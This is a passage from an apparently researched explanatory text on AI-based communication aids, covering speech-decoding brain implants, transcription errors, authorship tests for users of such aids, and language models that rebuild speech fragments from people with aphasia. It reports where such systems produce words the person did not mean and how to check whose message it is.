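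Repeating the sentence may not help. If the software combined the evidence from separate attempts, each favouring the refusal by 3 to 1, two attempts would give 9 to 1, still short of the ten-to-one prior, and three would give 27 to 1, enough to produce the right answer. But a device that decodes each attempt separately could output "I do want it" three times, and a listener would take the repetition as confirmation. Feeding earlier sentences to the language model, as Harrell's system has done since about a year after his surgery, could make this worse, because the first mistake becomes part of the context for the second attempt. Different wording, such as "take it away", is a better test because the language model doesn't start with the same bias.

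### Signals from outside the skull

Systems that decode speech from the brain without surgery normally have to work with weak signals. *MindVoice* (Bao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings from outside the skull as noisy and blurred, with only part of the information about speech preserved. Earlier methods produced audio that resembled speech on a chart of its frequencies but was unintelligible. *MindVoice* adds models that have already learned what speech normally sounds like from large amounts of other data.

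The system's prior can make the output intelligible, but a clearer sentence is not necessarily a more faithful one. Running the system without the person's signal shows how much it would have written anyway. MindVoice also reconstructs speech that people were hearing, so even a perfect version would recover someone else's words, while a communication aid has to recover what the person wants to say.

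### Recognizing slurred speech

Many people with ALS, cerebral palsy or Parkinson's disease have dysarthria, which is slurred or weak speech caused by poor muscle control. Often their families understand them well but strangers barely understand them. A speech recognizer works like the implant's software, but its input comes from a microphone instead of electrodes. In both, the language model has more influence over the text when the input is ambiguous. Slurred speech is ambiguous for a recognizer trained mostly on clear speakers, because the sounds fit many sentences about equally well.

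Training the recognizer on the person's own speech gives better evidence of what they said. In *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech* (2021), Green, MacDonald and colleagues asked 432 people with impaired speech to record at least 300 short phrases each. Recognizers built for people without speech impairments typically got 31% of the words wrong, while versions adjusted to each speaker got 4.6% wrong and did better than trained human transcribers. The speakers read the phrases aloud, and the phrases were short, so conversation would be harder. A few hours of recording is still worthwhile for someone who can speak, and people with a progressive disease should make the recordings early.

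### Text that nobody said

Some recognizers combine the evidence from the audio and the prior about language in one model. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is a neural network that processes audio and generates the transcript a piece at a time, as a language model does. It may keep generating text when the audio goes quiet.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper transcription system on recorded interviews with people with and without aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence or made up facts about people. In one case, a speaker described a boy who was about to take an umbrella, and the transcript also mentioned a knife and people being killed. Invented text was more common when speakers left longer pauses, which people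 with aphasia often do while they look for a word.

A one per cent rate of invented statements is low for subtitles, but for someone who relies on a transcript in a medical interview, it means that one recording in a hundred may attribute to them something they never said.

Developers have since tried to reduce invented text mainly by changing how programs handle silence. Many transcription programs now run a detector first and transcribe only the stretches that contain speech, and OpenAI's developers added an option that skips long silences where Whisper seems to be inventing text. This prevents many inventions, but a detector tuned to ordinary voices can classify very quiet or slurred speech as silence and delete what the person said. Anyone choosing such a program should test it on recordings of the person's own voice, pauses included, and count both invented and deleted words. Keeping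 the audio, with the time of each sentence marked, also lets someone check a surprising line.

### Copied sentences and free speech

To measure a decoder's accuracy, researchers need to know what the person was trying to say. In a copy task, a sentence appears on a screen, the person tries to say it, and the researchers compare the decoder's output with the original. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the original.

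By this measure, Harrell's implant has improved steadily. The review *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* reports that in 2024, the first study of him found 99.6% accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary and 97.5% with 125,000 words. The June 2026 paper by Card and colleagues reports 99.2% with the larger vocabulary, or one wrong word in 125. According to ALS News Today's *Researcher honored for AI brain implant that helps restore speech in ALS*, he held conversations at about 32 words a minute at the time of the first report, compared with the 56 he later averaged at home.

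Harrell reached that accuracy with one way of speaking and that speed with another. In copy tasks he was more than 99% accurate when he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, he averaged about 50 words a minute with 96.5% accuracy. He came to prefer mouthing in daily life because it tires him less.

Word error rate also treats all words alike. A decoder that turns "I do not want it" into "I do want it" has missed one word in five, an error rate of 20%. Turning "I do want cats" into "I do want cat" gives a higher error rate, 25%, though the meaning barely changes. A hospital that wants to know whether a decoder is safe to use for decisions should ask how often it drops or adds a "not", because the overall error rate doesn't measure this.

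Another limitation of copying is that the person deliberately attempts a sentence somebody else has written, whereas in conversation people hesitate, change their minds and mention names that are new to the language model. But in free speech only the speaker knows what they meant to say, so the home study relies on Harrell's own ratings of each sentence as correct, one word wrong, mostly correct or incorrect. The researchers told him to be strict, so that "cat" for "cats" would not count as correct.

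In the supplement to the study by Card and colleagues, Harrell explains that he marks a sentence as mostly correct if at least two-thirds of it is right, and that the longer sentences in this group are usually 85% to 95% right. A sentence missing the word "not" could meet the two-thirds rule, though Harrell says he now always tries to fix a sentence with a single mistake.

Nobody can independently check these ratings. When a reviewer asked about this before publication, the researchers replied in the *Peer Review File* that they had told Harrell the decoder learns from sentences he marks as correct, so careless marking would make it worse. He estimated that he pressed the wrong button less than 1% of the time. The researchers also said they could not reasonably ask him what he had meant every time a sentence came out wrong.

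His ratings still suggest that decoding was less accurate in everyday use than in the laboratory. His sentences averaged about 11 words. If each word had an independent 96.5% chance of being right, about two-thirds of 11-word sentences would contain no mistakes, but only 53% of his were exactly right at the first attempt. Part of that difference comes from his habit of running several sentences together, which gives more chances for an error. Card and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy was less consistent in independent conversation than in research sessions.

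The most important messages may get the least checking. Harrell turns the rating feature off three or four times a week, sometimes because he needs to talk quickly in an emergency. He also finds that sentences of three words or fewer, which would include "no", "stop" and "that hurts", come out worse because the language model has less context. People who use a similar system should agree with their carers beforehand on another way to give a yes or no, such as looking up or down.

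### From brain activity straight to a voice

Decoded text appears a moment after the attempt to speak and carries no tone. *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025), from the same laboratory, describes a system that turns brain activity recorded by 256 electrodes directly into sound, so a man with ALS hears a voice as he tries to talk. ALS News Today puts the delay at about 30 milliseconds and says the system can convey intonation, so the user can ask a question or stress a word.

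The 2025 system was much harder to understand than its best-known figure suggests. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between picking the right sentence from a list and writing down exactly what was said. Given six possible sentences, listeners matched the voice to the right one 94% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. When they transcribed the voice without a list, they typically got 44% of the words wrong.

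In November 2026 the team announced a large improvement. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports that the system turned the brain signals of a 46-year-old man with ALS into intelligible speech, and that a 58-year-old trained singer who had lost her voice to the disease sang a musical scale. According to a summary printed with the article, the delay was 10 milliseconds and a reanalysis raised the share of intelligible words to 94%. This is a much stronger result than the 94% from the six-sentence test because it measures individual words.

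Yang and colleagues list a word error rate of about 5% for the newer decoder, Brain2voice 2.0, on previously recorded brain activity. In such a test, the person cannot hear the voice and adjust to it, or stop when it makes a mistake. According to The Straits Times' summary, experts still want real-time tests.

The University of California's *Brain2voice 2.0*, a description for possible licensees, explains that the network predicts speech sounds and voice qualities together, and a separate program turns these into audio. The system has no time to compare 100 versions of a finished sentence, so its mistakes may tend to come out as mangled words, which a listener would question, whereas a text decoder would produce a fluent sentence that the person didn't mean. This protection is only partial, because the network has still learned the patterns of its training sentences.

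It matters whether the test sentences were new to the system, because a system that can only reproduce sentences from its training is in effect choosing from a list, and its user could not say anything that isn't on it. *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) describes another decoder that produces speech without first producing text and runs faster than real time, but handling sentences that were not in its training data remains an open problem.

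Immediate speech also removes the chance to read a sentence and reject it before others hear it. The speaker hears any mistake when everyone else does and has to correct it afterwards, as people do with slips of the tongue. This suits conversation, but text on a screen is safer for consenting to an operation.

### Output when nobody is trying to speak

A decoder that runs all day also receives signals when its user has nothing to say. When Harrell fell asleep with the system on, it sometimes detected speech and wrote nonsense sentences. The *Peer Review File* reports 3,714 sentences from times when he appeared to be tired or asleep, compared with 139,364 when he was alert. On 37% of days, there were at least five sentences from times when he appeared to be tired or asleep. The researchers assumed he was drowsy if the eye tracker had not found his eyes for two minutes, so a few of the 3,714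 may have been real attempts to talk.

These sentences did little harm, because the device speaks a sentence aloud only if Harrell chooses to play it, and visitors could see that he was asleep. Since the sixteenth month after surgery, he has been able to switch speech detection off. The same unintended output would be dangerous with a patient who lies still with closed eyes and whose family is hoping for a message. The decoder would have almost no evidence, and the language model could produce something the family would be glad to hear. Such a system needs to show words only when it has detected a deliberate attempt to speak, and its makers should report how often it produces words while the user sleeps.

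### Inner speech

Trying to move the mouth is tiring, and some people would find it easier to imagine speaking. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz et al., 2025) found that, in four people with implants, imagined sentences produce activity in the speech motor cortex similar to that of attempted speech, but weaker. A decoder with a vocabulary of 125,000 words got between 26% and 54% of the words in imagined sentences wrong, which is poor compared with attempted speech but far better than guessing.

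Harrell's silent mouthing differs from inner speech because he still moves his face. The distinction matters for privacy. A person who mouths a sentence has decided to say it, but people also silently rehearse remarks they then decide not to make, and run through worries they would never share. If a device speaks such a thought, the words are the person's own, but the person never chose to say them.

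Kunz and colleagues tested whether a decoder could pick up inner speech by accident. When participants silently counted shapes on a screen, the decoder could pick up some of the numbers, although nobody had asked them to say anything. The researchers then tried two safeguards. The first trained the decoder on examples of inner speech labelled as silence, so that it responded only to attempted speech. The second, for people who want to use inner speech, kept the decoder locked until the user imagined an unlikely phrase, "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognized more than 98% of the time.

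A passphrase protects only someone who can also lock the decoder again, and the user should be able to do so at any time without help. It does not ensure that the decoding is accurate, so the sentences still need checking. In experiments on inner speech, participants usually read or hear the sentence they are to imagine. Yang and colleagues point out that researchers have to separate the effect of that cue from the content they are trying to decode, because otherwise the decoder may be detecting what the person has just read or heard.

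Recorded signals raise a privacy concern because a better decoder could later extract more information from them. Harrell can turn on a privacy mode, in which the system still works but saves no data.

### Cloned voices

Harrell's device can read his sentences aloud in a synthetic voice trained on recordings from before his illness. He also asked for sound effects, and can play one by saying "sad trombone". These features matter to people who have had to speak for years in a machine's default voice. In Popular Science's *Brain implant helps woman with paralysis speak with her own voice again*, a woman in a 2025 trial in California says that hearing her own voice increased her "sense of embodiment".

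A cloned voice sounds like the person whose recordings the software learned from, whether it is speaking a correctly decoded sentence, a language model's mistake or words typed by a relative, so listeners can't tell from the voice who chose the words. They may also be more likely to believe a mistaken sentence in a voice they have known for decades. When the content matters, they need to see whether the person confirmed the sentence, which the device can show on the screen beside the text. Whoever looks after the device should also control who can type into the voice program.

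### Checks before the device speaks

Harrell reads each sentence before deciding whether the device will say it, and displaying alternatives makes mistakes easier to fix. From the seventh month after his surgery, he could choose among the five likeliest sentences. Later versions let him replace single words, but he could not insert a word until the sixteenth or seventeenth month. Before that, he could add a missing "not" by editing only if one of the alternatives contained it. When he corrected a sentence, he changed about one word in eight. He estimates that he can fully correct a faulty sentence only 30% to 40% of the time.

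The alternatives come from the same scores as the first choice, so if the language model gives one meaning a much higher score, the list may fill with variations on that meaning. A safer design would show the sentence that best matches the signal alone next to the one the full system ranks first. In the worked example, the two would differ by the word "not", and the device could ask the person which one they meant.

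The designers can also reduce the language model's influence by raising the prior to a power *w* between 0 and 1:

score = P(signal | sentence) × P(sentence)^*w*

In the worked example, setting *w* to one-half reduces the ten-to-one preference to about 3.2 to 1, and the system still narrowly chooses "I do want it". At one-quarter, the preference falls to 1.8 to 1, and the system correctly chooses "I do not want it" with 63% confidence. At zero, the system uses only the signal, and its confidence rises to 75%.

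A low setting for the language model's influence would make everyday conversation worse, because its repairs are usually right. It makes sense as a direct mode that the person switches on for a decision, accepting some garbled words in return for fewer mistakes that sound fluent.

Harrell can also spell words out, either by trying to say the names of letters one at a time or by typing on a keyboard that he controls with his eyes.

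## Testing who wrote the message

Casey Harrell can say when his decoder gets a sentence wrong. Many people who use AI to communicate cannot, or can do so only through the device that may have written the sentence. Their families and clinicians need a test of who chose the words that does not depend on how convincing they sound.

Testers can adapt the message-passing test, which showed that helpers were writing the messages in facilitated communication (FC). FC testers had to control only what the helper knew, but testers of an AI system also have to control what information the software can access, because it may get the answer from a camera, a microphone, earlier conversations or a profile that a relative wrote.

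### Setting up the test

In each trial the person sees one of four pictures, say a dog, a boat, an apple or a chair, and uses the communication aid to tell the tester which one it was. In a third of the trials the software receives the same picture, which tests whether the equipment can produce a right answer at all. In another third it receives no picture, so a right answer has to come from the person. In the remaining third it receives a different one of the four, and the answer shows whether the person or the software decided the message.

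The software should receive its picture the way it normally gets information about the user's surroundings. If the aid has a camera, the tester can put the picture in front of the camera. If the aid works from written notes, the tester can add "The user is looking at a picture of a boat."

The easiest way to keep the answer secret is to show the pictures on a tablet that only the person can see. The tablet hides each picture before the aid's camera and microphone come on. Nobody else in the room then knows the answer, so nobody can reveal it by leaning forward, as Clever Hans's owner did. An assistant who normally helps with a switch or a cushion can still do so, but should not see the tablet or the software's notes.

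The tablet should choose the type of trial at random and draw each picture independently of earlier ones, as if rolling a four-sided die. If it showed each picture equally often, someone could work out the last few answers by elimination. The tester should also wipe the software's memory between trials so that it can't reuse information from earlier ones. In the Finnish school tests by Saloviita and colleagues, one child's typing named a stapler and a glasses case when the facilitator could see nothing, but the facilitator had seen both objects in an earlier round.

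The person should know how the test works, including that the software will sometimes have the wrong picture and that the aim is to get the right answer out anyway. A few practice trials will make this clearer. The aid should have its usual settings, and there should be no time limit. The Finnish researchers cut the number of items after judging a pilot test too tiring for the children and their helpers. They then gave each child three to five sessions of 20 or 30 minutes over four months. Sixty trials at a minute each would fill two or three such sessions, and someone who selects letters by scanning would need more.

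Before the first trial, the tester writes down what will count as correct. "Puppy" might count for the dog, while an answer that names two of the pictures would not count for either. An unanswered trial stays in the total. The answer is the message the person finally decides to send, after any corrections, because rejecting a wrong suggestion is part of being the author. Someone who knows neither the picture nor the type of trial then reads each message and notes which of the four pictures it names. Sessions are worth filming, because Saloviita and colleagues had no record from which to check that the therapist had followed the procedure.

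Single nouns are a poor test of aids that turn a word or two into a full sentence. The tester can show the person a more detailed picture, such as a rabbit asleep in a cage, give the software only the word "sleeping", and count the details in the resulting sentence that the hint does not contain. This is how the Finnish researchers found that their facilitators were describing a girl in bed.

### Reading the scores

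With 20 trials of each type, a guesser gets 5 of 20 right on average. The binomial formula used earlier for yes-or-no questions, with *p* now one quarter, gives a 1.4% chance of getting 10 or more right. That makes 10 a reasonable pass mark when the software has no picture.

The pass mark should be higher when the software has a different picture. The software's picture is never the right answer in those trials, so a guesser that always avoided it would be right one time in three and would score 10 or more in 9% of tests. A pass mark of 12 reduces this to 1.3%.

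The table gives results for two invented users, Amir and Joan, whose aids turn a couple of key presses into a sentence.

| What the software received | Amir, correct out of 20 | Joan, correct out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The picture the person saw | 17 | 17 |
| No picture | 6 | 16 |
| A different picture | 3 | 15 |

Anyone who saw only the 17s would think both aids worked well. Families are usually in this position, because in daily life the software tends to have the same information as the user.

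When the software had no picture, Amir scored 6, about as well as someone guessing. Random answers would score at least that high in 38% of tests. When the software had a different picture from Amir's, 14 of his 20 answers named the software's picture. Random answers would name it at least that often in about one in 34,000 tests, so the software was writing his messages.

This does not show that Amir has nothing to say. He may have pressed the right keys and the software overrode them, or he may have been too tired to reject its sentence. The tester may be able to tell which from the log of his key presses. The tester should then repeat the test with the AI switched off and let him choose directly among the four pictures. If he gets 15 right, he can answer, and the AI's sentences have been replacing his answers. If he gets about 5 again, the tester should look for a movement that he controls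 better.

Joan got 15 of 20 right when the software had the wrong picture. Even someone with a one-in-three chance of guessing each answer would do that well only about once in 6,000 tests, so Joan was deciding the message. But three of her five wrong answers named the software's picture, so she could not always stop it from replacing hers. That matters little when she is talking about a dog, but it is a good reason for her to spell out the key words when she is talking about an operation.

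Other results will fall in between. If nine answers name the person's picture and nine the software's, the system conveys the person's choice only about half the time. The sensible response is to reduce how much the AI writes and test again.

### Running the software without the person

Another check doesn't require the user to do anything. The tester runs the software with its usual profile, conversation and camera view but no input from the user, and reads the messages it produces. The tester can also give it somebody else's input, or the user's key presses from a different conversation. If these messages are as convincing as those produced from the user's actual input, a message being convincing is not evidence that the user wrote it.

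In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that programs designed to turn EEG recordings into sentences could score about as well on random noise as on brain signals. Part of the problem was a scoring method called teacher forcing, which gives the program the correct earlier words at every step. For example, a program given "the boy ate the" can guess "cake" without using the brain signal.

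*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) describes a stricter version of the comparison, using a standard set of recordings called ZuCo. The researchers trained and tested the programs on noise, and the scores were statistically indistinguishable from those with real EEG. They then built a benchmark, COFETT, in which volunteers imagined the same sentences several times and the programs were not given the earlier words of each sentence. On COFETT, scores collapsed when noise replaced the EEG. A buyer should want to see a large gap between scores on real recordings and scores on noise from any system that claims to convey what a person means.

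Random noise differs from a real signal in many ways, so doing better on real recordings than on noise is a fairly weak test. A harder control uses real signals matched to the wrong sentences. *RAG-based EEG-to-Text Translation Using Deep Learning and LLMs* (2026) shuffled the recordings in this way, ran them through the same program, and compared the results with those from the correct pairings for each volunteer. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) repeats the advice that developers should show a significant advantage over noise, and report its size and uncertainty, before they claim that a program has learned anything from the brain.

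For a communication aid, relatives and friends can be the judges. The tester shows them 20 pairs of messages, each with one real message and one that the software produced without the user, and asks them to pick the real one from each pair. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. If the judges do no better than chance, their saying "that sounds just like him" is not evidence that he wrote a message. If they can tell the messages apart, the user's input is changing the output, though not necessarily in the way the user meant.

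Running the software with no input also shows its default output. In the worked example of a decoder, the program wrote "I do want it" when the signal carried no information. Suppose a device with no input answers "Do you want the operation?" with "Yes, please go ahead". If the same words appear when the patient is using it, they are weak evidence of consent, and the doctor should ask in another way. "No, not yet" would be better evidence because something must have changed the output from its default, although that could be a stray key press.

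### After a pass

Passing a four-picture naming test shows that the person could control which of four nouns the system produced, on that day and with those settings. Naming one of four pictures takes two bits of information. A sentence such as "I'd like to live with my sister, but not while her son is there" contains far more, and a language model could supply most of it from a single key press and a family profile.

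Testers can raise the difficulty in steps. The person might watch a short film while the software is off and then describe it, and a scorer would count the details that appear only in the film. Opinions are harder to test because there is no right answer to compare them with. The tester can ask about the same matter on another day, phrase the question the other way round, and check whether the answers are consistent. The suggestions must be switched off for this, because a model that works from a fixed profile will also give consistent answers.

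A pass can also go out of date if the person becomes more tired or ill, a new assistant arrives, or the manufacturer replaces the language model. Zisk and Niemeijer (2025), who work for the communication app maker AssistiveWare, point out in *Let's Look Before We Leap* that companies have added AI features to products without clearly telling users. Users and their carers should repeat at least a short version of the test after any such change they know about.

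### Other evidence of authorship

Most of the evidence families and developers collect in daily use is easier to get than a test result. The table shows how much of that evidence a fluent model could produce even if the person contributed nothing.

| Evidence | What it can show | Could the model produce it without the person? |
|---|---|---|
| The person confirms the message | The person accepts the wording | Yes, if the software also writes the confirmation; no, if it comes through a separate yes or no that the person has shown they control |
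| The person makes few corrections | The wording is acceptable, or correcting it is too much work | Yes |
| The person reviews the logs later | Which words the person entered, and whether they now agree with the rest | It cannot fake an accurate record of key presses, but it can write sentences the person later accepts |
| The style matches the person's | The text resembles the person's earlier writing | Yes |
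| The message achieves its purpose | The listener understood and did something useful | Yes, if the software could guess the purpose |
| Automated scoring finds the right meaning | The message is close to a reference sentence | Yes, if the reference is predictable |
| The person passes with a conflicting picture | The person decided the answers in the test | No, apart from a lucky pass |

Asking the person to confirm a message is the most useful everyday check, but people confirm text that misrepresents them. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political issues. An AI model wrote a version from each person's rating, notes or full paragraph, which the person could edit until it reflected their opinion. People changed the AI's text only 23% of the time,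 usually slightly, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better.

Readers who did not know which texts involved AI judged the same people to be more confident, more optimistic, less angry and more extreme in their views when they wrote with it. Most of the writers had said they did not want to seem more extreme. Warning a new group of writers about this distortion did not make them edit more. The distortion was about twice as large when the model had only a rating or notes to work from as when it rewrote a full paragraph. A person who communicates by a few key presses can give the model only that kind of brief input. The writers could also edit freely with an ordinary keyboard, so the distortion would probably be at least as large for someone who types two words a minute.

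A writer can also agree sincerely with a text whose ideas came from the machine. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. The researchers had given it opinions, and they caution that a more neutral tool may have less influence.

The tester can check how reliable a person's confirmations are by mixing in some plainly false sentences, after telling the person that this will happen. A person born in Leeds who accepts "I was born in Leeds" but rejects "I was born in Peru" is reading the sentences, while one who accepts both is either not checking them or cannot refuse easily enough. A low correction rate has the same two explanations, so it helps to record, as Frisch and colleagues suggest, when users accept a sentence that is only close enough and when they feel they have to edit it.

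Frisch and colleagues also suggest asking users to review their logs, but this works only if the log records who supplied what, because people forget. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues had 184 people think up ideas and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot, and asked them a week later who had produced what. When the AI had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, the odds of correctly naming the source of the idea were 95% lower than when the person had done both. Someone who would otherwise be right nine times in ten would then be right about three times in ten. Participants also overestimated their accuracy. Reviewing the log on the same day, with the AI's words in a different colour, would avoid most of the problem.

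Style is much weaker evidence. A program can count how often each text uses common words and short strings of letters, then group texts with similar counts. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* (Nicoli, Pavon and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to texts from two Italian centres that use FC. The researchers reasoned that if the facilitators alone were writing, texts from different users who shared a facilitator should have similar styles. They found that each user's style was detectable alongside the facilitator's, and concluded that the two were co-authors.

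Facilitators could produce this pattern by writing differently for each person, as people do when they write dialogue for characters. Nicoli and colleagues acknowledge this and say that style analysis cannot show whose thoughts a text expresses. Style analysis is even less informative with AI, because a model trained on somebody's messages, like the one Weinberg and colleagues built, is designed to reproduce that person's style. Research they cite suggests that people feel a text is theirs mainly when they have had more influence over it, and that imitating their style does not achieve this by itself.

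Frisch and colleagues propose two other measures that suit AI well. One is whether the message achieved its purpose, such as getting the right drink. The other uses a language model to judge whether a message means the same as an intended sentence, since counting wrong words penalises a good paraphrase. Both need a control, because software that knows a man's usual order can get him his coffee without any input from him, and the EEG studies showed that noise can score well against a reference. In the laboratory, researchers can give participants a goal in advance, but Frisch and colleagues accept that finding out what a user intended remains difficult elsewhere.

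That laboratory practice suggests a gentler form of the message-passing test. If the goal is on a card that only the user has read, such as "ask for peppermint tea and a window seat", success in the café is good evidence that the user wrote the message, because the software would have no basis for generating either request.

### Is it fair to ask for a test?

Some listeners already assume that the words of a person who uses AAC are someone else's. Zisk and Niemeijer distinguish this presumed inauthenticity from real inauthenticity, in which a language model invents or alters content. They warn that the presumption makes real inauthenticity more damaging for people who use AAC. An engineer who has used a speech-generating device for 30 years may reasonably feel insulted if a bank asks her to name pictures of dogs before it will listen to her.

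Röttger et al. cite estimates that hundreds of millions of people use AI to write, but nobody tests whether an email from a colleague who can speak expresses the colleague's own thoughts. That colleague, however, can disown the email by speaking. This suggests that a fair reason to test someone is that they have no independent way to say "I didn't mean that", not that they have a disability or use AI.

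Heyworth, Chan and Lawson make a stronger objection in *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*. They argue that researchers who rely on message passing assume from the start that non-speaking autistic people are incompetent, then read every failure as proof. They call this "epistemological violence", meaning the harm researchers do by presenting as fact an interpretation based on a group's supposed inferiority. They also point out that language-based intelligence tests underestimate many non-speaking autistic people, and that critics have dismissed some who later learned to type alone.

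Their point about intelligence tests is a good one, but a message-passing test does not measure intelligence. A brilliant person would fail it if the software wrote the answers. Presuming that someone is competent is also a reason to find out what they are trying to say, and the presumption doesn't help them if the software wrote the words. As with facilitated communication, anxiety could not explain 14 answers that name the picture shown to the software.

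The test can also fail people who are communicating for themselves. Someone whose own answer gets through 60% of the time will miss the pass mark of 12 about two times in five. If carers respond by taking the device away, they may silence a person whose own answers were getting through more often than not. The Transmitter's account of the dispute over a 2023 research meeting shows how hard it can be to settle doubts about who wrote a message. Howard Shane worried that one non-speaking participant delivered mostly prepared statements from a tablet. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who respects his work on facilitated communication, replied that it is "anti-science" to deny that anyone at all is capable of independent communication.

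Connie Kasari's online conversations with the two typists at that meeting were a reasonable test of authorship for people whose devices did not generate text. Such conversations would be much less reliable now for anyone whose aid contains a language model, because the model could generate replies for hours. The organisers would need to know that the model was off.

The argument for testing starts from the same right to communicate that Heyworth, Chan and Lawson invoke. In the subtitle of his 2023 article "Stolen Voices", Stephen Camarata writes that autistic people who use AAC have "a right to message authorship protections". Hemsley and colleagues, who include an autistic adult, treat authorship testing as a way to safeguard people's right to communicate for themselves. In *Whose Voice Is It?*, a guide for families and schools, Elleseff (2026) describes the aim as protecting people's own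 words from being replaced by somebody else's. All three were writing about human helpers, but the argument applies equally to software that can answer in someone's name.

The case for a right to authorship protection is persuasive because a false message harms the person it is attributed to. Amir's family may be delighted by how much his new aid says while he is trying to tell them that his leg hurts. But because the right belongs to the person using the aid, it entitles that person to have others check the system, and does not give sceptical officials a general licence to demand proof before listening.

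### When to test

Manufacturers and clinics should test the software before anyone tests the person. They can run it without input, and can ask speaking volunteers to use it through a single switch with the wrong picture loaded. If the volunteers cannot get their answers out either, the fault is in the product, and it has been found without asking a disabled person to prove anything.

A message-passing test with the person is warranted when the software or a helper could have supplied the content, the person cannot reliably confirm or reject it separately, and somebody intends to act on it in a way that would be hard to undo. If the first two conditions hold but the person is only chatting about football, no test is needed. Harrell does not need one before he signs a contract either, because he can answer questions about it by spelling with his eyes. A sudden improvement in what a person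 appears able to say is also a good reason to test, particularly if it began on the day the person started using the AI.

Clinics could also offer the test to everyone who starts using an aid that writes sentences, so that it seems less like an accusation. The person can refuse, and others should then treat the AI's sentences as unconfirmed and rely on whatever the person can express without them.

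Everyone involved should agree beforehand what will follow a failed test. It should lead to less AI writing, a better switch or another attempt on a different day, and the person should keep some means of communication throughout. Carers should also keep checking urgent messages, whoever may have written them. For example, if Amir's aid produces "my leg hurts", somebody should look at his leg.

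## Aphasia and dementia

To reliably approve a sentence on a screen, a person has to understand it, compare it with what they meant, and reject it if the two differ. Casey Harrell can do all of this. Many people with aphasia or dementia can still speak, point and nod but fail at one of these steps, and often neither they nor their listeners notice. An "accept" button records the same agreement whether or not the person has completed these steps.

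### Why people accept the wrong sentence

Understanding a sentence takes more than recognising its words. *A quick aphasia battery for efficient, reliable, and multidimensional assessment* describes a test that includes the question "Are doctors treated by patients?" Someone who catches only "doctors", "treated" and "patients" will probably answer yes. S.A., the man who had lost much of his brain's language area, had this difficulty. If he meant "I owe my brother money" and a device offered "My brother owes me money", he would recognise every word and might well accept it.

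*Using Yes or No Questions*, a guide for families, warns that some people with aphasia know whether they mean "yes" or "no" but say the wrong one. It suggests adding a gesture or picture.

Some people say yes because they are unsure or tired of trying. Acquiescence, the tendency to answer yes whatever the question, is stronger when a person of low status answers questions from someone of high status, according to a research abstract reproduced in Behaviorist Book Club's *Assessment & Research*. Many patients experience conversations with doctors this way. In *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (Mao, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a 46-year-old man with aphasia told interviewers that after several failed attempts to make himself understood, he gives up or agrees with the other person, even if that isn't what he meant. He might do the same with a device that offers him one wrong sentence after another.

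Forgetting adds to the problem in dementia, though perhaps less than one would expect. Kinchin, Conlon and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reporting quality of life in mild-to-moderate Alzheimer’s disease*, asked 23 people to think aloud while they answered questionnaires about their lives. Some lost track of the question while working out an answer, and people frequently chose the last option they had heard. But only four of the 82 errors came from trouble recalling the relevant facts, while 42 came from misunderstanding the question, most often when it used abstract ideas such as "dignity" or "doing things that make you feel valued". A sentence such as "My independence matters to me" is therefore harder for them to check than "I want to cook my own dinner".

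The people in the study also looked for approval, often asking "Is that right?" or glancing at the relative beside them. One man went back and forth over how independent he was until his partner said "In a few things", and he adopted that answer. In *A qualitative exploration of the content and face validity of preference-based measures*, a carer explained that people with dementia might also hide problems because they "didn't want anyone to take them out of their own home". A finished sentence suggested by an AI system gives the same kind of hint as the partner's remark, and someone eager to give the right answer may accept it.

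### Rebuilding a sentence from fragments

Suppose a woman with aphasia is in hospital and a nurse asks about her plans. She says, "Home ... no ... Peter." A speech recogniser turns this into text, and an app passes it to a language model with the nurse's question and an instruction to write what the speaker probably meant. The model keeps the words that fit, drops the hesitations and fills the gaps with words that commonly appear in such sentences. It could produce either of these:

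- "I don't want to go home to Peter."
- "I don't want to go into a home. I want to stay with Peter."

The fragment fits both sentences, so the model's choice depends on what people usually say and on how the nurse phrased her question. If she asked, "Are you ready to go home?", the model is more likely to choose the first, whatever the patient meant. Asking the patient to confirm the choice may not help, because both sentences contain "home", "no" and "Peter". It would be better to show the patient photographs of her house and of a care home and let her point to the one she is refusing.

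The first tests of such apps were small. In *Generative AI Applied to AAC for Aphasia*, Bailey, Herget and colleagues (2024) had three people with moderate aphasia try Aphasia-GPT, a web app that listens to the user and lists well-formed sentences based on what they said. The researchers concluded that it might best suit people who speak haltingly but pronounce most words correctly, because it handled unclear speech less well.

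*Reconstructing impaired language using generative AI for people with aphasia* (Adikari, Alahakoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test, using 1,982 remarks by 180 people from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded and transcribed interviews. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a few examples of each type of error, along with the preceding exchanges, and asked it to rebuild each remark. The 80% accuracy they report is an average similarity score, which uses another language model to measure how close two sentences are in meaning, not the share of remarks rebuilt correctly. The task was easier than real conversation because people had already marked the wrong words in each transcript, and the researchers replaced those words with blanks.

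The study's own examples show how little the score says about whether a sentence is safe to act on.

| Fragment | What the model wrote | What the transcribers think the person meant | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He ___ the ball again" | "He hit the ball again" | "He kicked the ball again" | 0.87 |
| "I don't feel ___" | "I feel good" | "I don't feel good" | 0.88 |
| "I feel ___ now" | "I feel fine now" | "I feel tired now" | 0.89 |

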